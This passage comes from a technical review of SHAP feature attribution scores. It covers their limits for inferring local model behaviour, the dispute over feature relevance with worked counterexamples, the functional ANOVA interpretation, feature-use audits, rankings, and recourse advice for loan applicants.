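They also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 inputs from each, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature was better than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The SHAP scores for the tabular data were computed from 100 background rows and 500 sampled coalitions, so sampling error may have contributed to SHAP's poor results there.

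The theorem limits what a user can learn from one explanation, but a plot of many people's scores against their feature values shows more. In a one-feature model, the plotted curve has the same shape as the model, because each person's score is their prediction minus the same average. But to draw that curve near 0.5, the software has to run the model at neighbouring values, and the user could compare those predictions directly.

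Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct comparison. They calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The check produces no false positives and detects over 90% of real effects, provided the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate.

*Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason for designing an attribution method without completeness, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that lacks either property, but such a method may still be unable to answer questions about local behaviour. The theorem is about what users can infer from scores that have both properties. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no method can have a small set of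 reasonable properties at once, which is a different claim, since SHAP has both completeness and linearity.

### Smooth models and the dispute over relevance

A separate line of criticism starts from logic. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) compares SHAP scores with a yes-or-no notion of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their explained values keeps the prediction within a threshold $\delta$ of the original, however the other features vary over their whole range. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any member is removed.

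The running example shows that a feature's score may not match its relevance. At (0.9, 0), the prediction is 0, and fixing $x_2=0$ guarantees this whatever $x_1$ is. So only $x_2$ is relevant, but $x_1$ has a score of 0.10. At (0.9, 0.5), for any $\delta$ below 0.45, neither feature alone guarantees a prediction within $\delta$ of 0.45. Both are therefore relevant, but $x_2$ has a score of 0.

Létoffé and colleagues construct models in which both disagreements occur at the same point. Critics could call their earlier examples artificial because they treated class labels as numbers, so the 2024 paper adds models with real-valued inputs and outputs. One is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how fast its output can change, a property that researchers associate with robustness. With its free parameter $\alpha$ set to 1/4, we can write it as $f=1+(x_1-1)\cdot s$, where $s$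 depends on the region:

| | $x_2\le 1$ | $x_2\ge 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1\le 1$ | $s=1$ | $s=7x_2-6$ |
| $x_1\ge 1$ | $s=2$ | $s=3-x_2$ |

Both features are independent and uniform between 0 and 2, and the explained point is (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. If only $x_1=1$ is known, the prediction is 1 for every $x_2$. If only $x_2=1$ is known, the prediction averages 0.5 for low $x_1$ and 2 for high $x_1$, so the value is 1.25. When $x_2$ is above 1, those two averages are −1.25 and 1.75, which gives 0.25. The overall average is therefore halfway between 1.25 and 0.25, or 0.75. The scores are

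$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.75)+(1-1.25)\big]=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(1.25-0.75)+(1-1)\big]=0.25.$$

At this point, changing $x_2$ alone has no effect on the prediction, yet $x_2$ gets the whole difference from the average. Raising $x_1$ to 1.1 would raise the prediction to 1.2, yet $x_1$ gets a score of zero. Smoothness does not prevent this. Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to round off the model's corners so that it has any desired number of derivatives and still produces the same scores.

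Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva restated the argument in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026). They set $\alpha$ to 1/4 for this model but print the averages for $\alpha=1/2$, which would give $x_2$ a score of 0.5. The score of $x_1$ is zero for both values of $\alpha$.

The choice of threshold $\delta$ has little effect on this conclusion. For any $\delta$ below 2, only $x_1$ is relevant, so its zero score and the non-zero score of $x_2$ are both errors. From 2 up to 8, fixing either feature is enough, so both are relevant and only the zero score of $x_1$ is an error. A threshold of 2 would be very loose for a prediction of 1.

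Whether a SHAP score is misleading depends much more on whether the reader wants to know about relevance. The 2026 paper defines a score as misleading when it disagrees with relevance, so every disagreement counts as misleading by definition. Relevance concerns which feature values guarantee the prediction, and SHAP scores cannot show this. They explain why the prediction differs from the average. In that comparison, $x_2=1$ is a favourable value, because a low $x_1$ lowers the prediction much more when $x_2$ is above 1. The score of $x_1$ is also zero only in a narrow spot. With $x_2$ still at 1, it is 0.19 when $x_1=1.1$ and −0.19 when $x_1=0.9$.

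Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function, so that a coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. In general, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. However, the scores lose information about the size of each feature's effect. Take the model $100x_1+x_2$, with both features between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.1. Neither feature alone guarantees the prediction, so each scores 1/2, even though $x_1$ can change the output a hundred times as much as $x_2$.

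For complex models, the program nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. If that sample is an ordinary table in which no continuous value repeats, fixing any one feature leaves only the explained row. Every non-empty coalition then has value 1, and all features get equal scores, just as with row matching in conditional SHAP. The nuSHAP experiments avoided this by reusing the inputs that SHAP had generated, which repeat the explained values. The average rank-biased overlap between the two programs' rankings ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on measurements of iris flowers, where 1 means identical rankings. This disagreement can't show which program is wrong, because they measure different things.

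### Scores as shares of effects and interactions

The best defence of SHAP scores is that they have an exact meaning in terms of the model. One can write any model as a constant, plus an effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair, and so on. If $f_S$ is the term for a set of features $S$, then

$$f(x)=\sum_{S} f_S(x_S),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

Each feature keeps its own effect and gets an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. The terms come from the value function by adding and subtracting coalition values:

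$$f_S=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

For the running example, this gives

$$x_1x_2=0.25+0.5(x_1-0.5)+0.5(x_2-0.5)+(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5).$$

These are the terms at four points:

| Point | Effect of $x_1$ | Effect of $x_2$ | Interaction | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.08 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
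| (0.9, 0) | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.35 |

The effect of $x_1$ is the same in every row, so the changes in its score come entirely from its half of the interaction. In the counterexample, the Lipschitz model at (1, 1) has an effect of 0.25 for $x_1$, an effect of 0.50 for $x_2$ and an interaction of −0.50. The score of $x_1$ is zero there because half the interaction cancels its effect. In the running example, $x_2$ scores zero at (0.9, 0.5) because its effect and its half of the interaction are both zero, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot distinguish the two cases.

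When the features are independent, this decomposition is the functional ANOVA, which statisticians have long used to study complicated functions. Every term then averages zero over each of its features, and the terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the predictions is the sum of the terms' variances. In the running example, the two separate effects each account for 3/7 of the variance and the interaction accounts for 1/7. Herren and Hahn note in a 2026 revision of their paper that the formula for the shares also holds for dependent features, but the terms are then no longer functional ANOVA terms. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) instead starts from a generalised ANOVA that allows dependence and defines Shapley scores from its terms.

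Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, used the decomposition to establish when scores describe a model completely. If a model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of one curve per feature, all interactions are zero, and the marginal score is

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

The score is then the height of the feature's curve above the curve's average, even if the features are dependent. Conditional SHAP recovers the curves only when the features are independent.

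For an additive model, the difference between a feature's scores at two values is the amount the prediction changes when only that feature moves between them. In $x_1^2+x_2$ with uniform features, $x_1$ has a score of 0.477 at 0.9 and −0.083 at 0.5, so lowering $x_1$ from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the prediction by 0.56, whatever $x_2$ is. The model's slope in a feature is therefore the slope of a plot of the feature's scores against its values, and can't be read from a single score. In a test with an additive model of commuting, Bordt and von Luxburg found that KernelSHAP's scores with default settings lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

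This fails when features interact. In the running example with $x_1=0.9$, the score of $x_2$ rises by 0.7 for each unit of $x_2$, while the prediction rises by 0.9. *InstaSHAP* (2025) includes a theorem that SHAP succeeds on a class of models if and only if the models in it have no interactions. How much this matters depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg found that additive models were often nearly as accurate as more complicated ones, but that a random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features.

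Reporting interactions separately would remove the ambiguity, but interactions are harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a chequerboard pattern, which consists of a single interaction, using between 100 and 1,000,000 data points for each average. With few points, the estimates showed false effects involving fewer features. They could measure an interaction of three features precisely. They could also detect an interaction of seven, but measuring it precisely would have required an impractical number of points.

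The decomposition makes scores well defined, but it doesn't establish that one value function is right. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that every way of splitting a model into such terms corresponds to some value function, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) extended the link to other attribution methods that work by removing features. So choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP means choosing what counts as a feature's own effect. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) identifies the decomposition that matches marginal SHAP, in which a feature's own effect is its partial dependence curve minus the overall average prediction. The curve shows, for each value of the feature, the average prediction when everyone is given that value.

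### Checking whether a model uses a feature

If a model ignores a feature for every possible input, the feature's exact marginal score is zero. A non-zero exact marginal score therefore proves that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs. A conditional score can be non-zero even when the model ignores the feature, because the feature may be correlated with another one.

The reverse inference fails even if the marginal score is zero for every person in the data. Suppose a model uses income, in three bands, and the type of employment contract:

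| Income | Contract | Share of the data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | A | 25% | 0.25 |
| middle | A | 25% | 0 |
| low | B | 25% | 0.25 |
| high | B | 25% | 0 |
| high | A | never occurs | 1 |
| middle | B | never occurs | 1 |

For real people, the prediction depends only on whether income is low. Take someone with a middle income and contract A. The average prediction is 0.125. It is 0.5 if only the income is known, 0.375 if only the contract is known and 0 if both are. The score of income is

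$$\tfrac12\big[(0.5-0.125)+(0-0.375)\big]=0.$$

The same happens in the other three real cases, while the contract gets 0.125 or −0.125. An auditor with exact scores for the whole population would conclude that the model ignores income and relies on the contract. These scores arise because marginal SHAP's averages include the two combinations that never occur.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found such cases for continuous features and proposed a simple remedy, which is to shuffle each column of the table separately before computing the scores. The explained points then also include combinations of values that never occur together in the data. In the example, this raises the average absolute score of income from 0 to 0.19. They prove that if a feature's exact score is zero for all such combinations, the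 model does not use the feature on any of them. They also prove that if a feature's average absolute score on shuffled data is small, leaving it out changes the predictions little. The second guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, however poorly it approximates the exact scores.

A large score on shuffled data may reflect only unrealistic inputs, so the procedure is better at showing that a model does not use a feature than at showing that it relies on the feature for realistic inputs. To check whether decisions vary with a feature that the model does not take as input, an auditor needs conditional scores instead.

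### Ranking features

Marginal scores can rank features by how much their values account for the gap between one prediction and the average prediction, with interactions split equally. They don't rank features by how sensitive the prediction is to them. At (0.9, 0.5) in the running example, $x_1$ has a higher score than $x_2$ (0.20 against 0) but a smaller slope (0.5 against 0.9). Conditional scores rank features by how much their values reveal about the prediction.

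A ranking for one model may not carry over to an equally accurate one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. For example, the earlier models $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ make the same predictions on all real data, but marginal SHAP ranks their two features in opposite orders. A ranking must therefore change between the models, be unfaithful to one of them, or leave the two features unordered, as happens when they are treated as a single player.

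### Advising a person what to change

Suppose the lender in the running example approves applications with a prediction of at least 0.54, and an applicant at (0.9, 0.5) gets 0.45. The SHAP scores of 0.20 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ draw attention to $x_1$, but raising $x_1$ to its maximum of 1 only brings the prediction to 0.50. Raising $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0.6 would get the application approved.

Marginal and conditional SHAP are not suited to this task because they compare the applicant with other people, not with the applicant's own alternatives. Baseline Shapley can do it if the reference input is the applicant's input after the proposed change. With (0.9, 0.6) as the reference, $x_2$ gets −0.09, which is exactly what the applicant loses by staying at 0.5. But this is just the difference between two predictions, which can be calculated without Shapley values.

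In one test in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), 41.0% of the people a model had turned down could get the outcome they wanted by changing one feature. Another 36.8% had to change at least two together, and 22.2% could not get it through any change available to them. A list of SHAP scores looks much the same for all three groups. To advise an applicant, a lender has to work out which changes are possible, including those that must be made together, and run the model on each.
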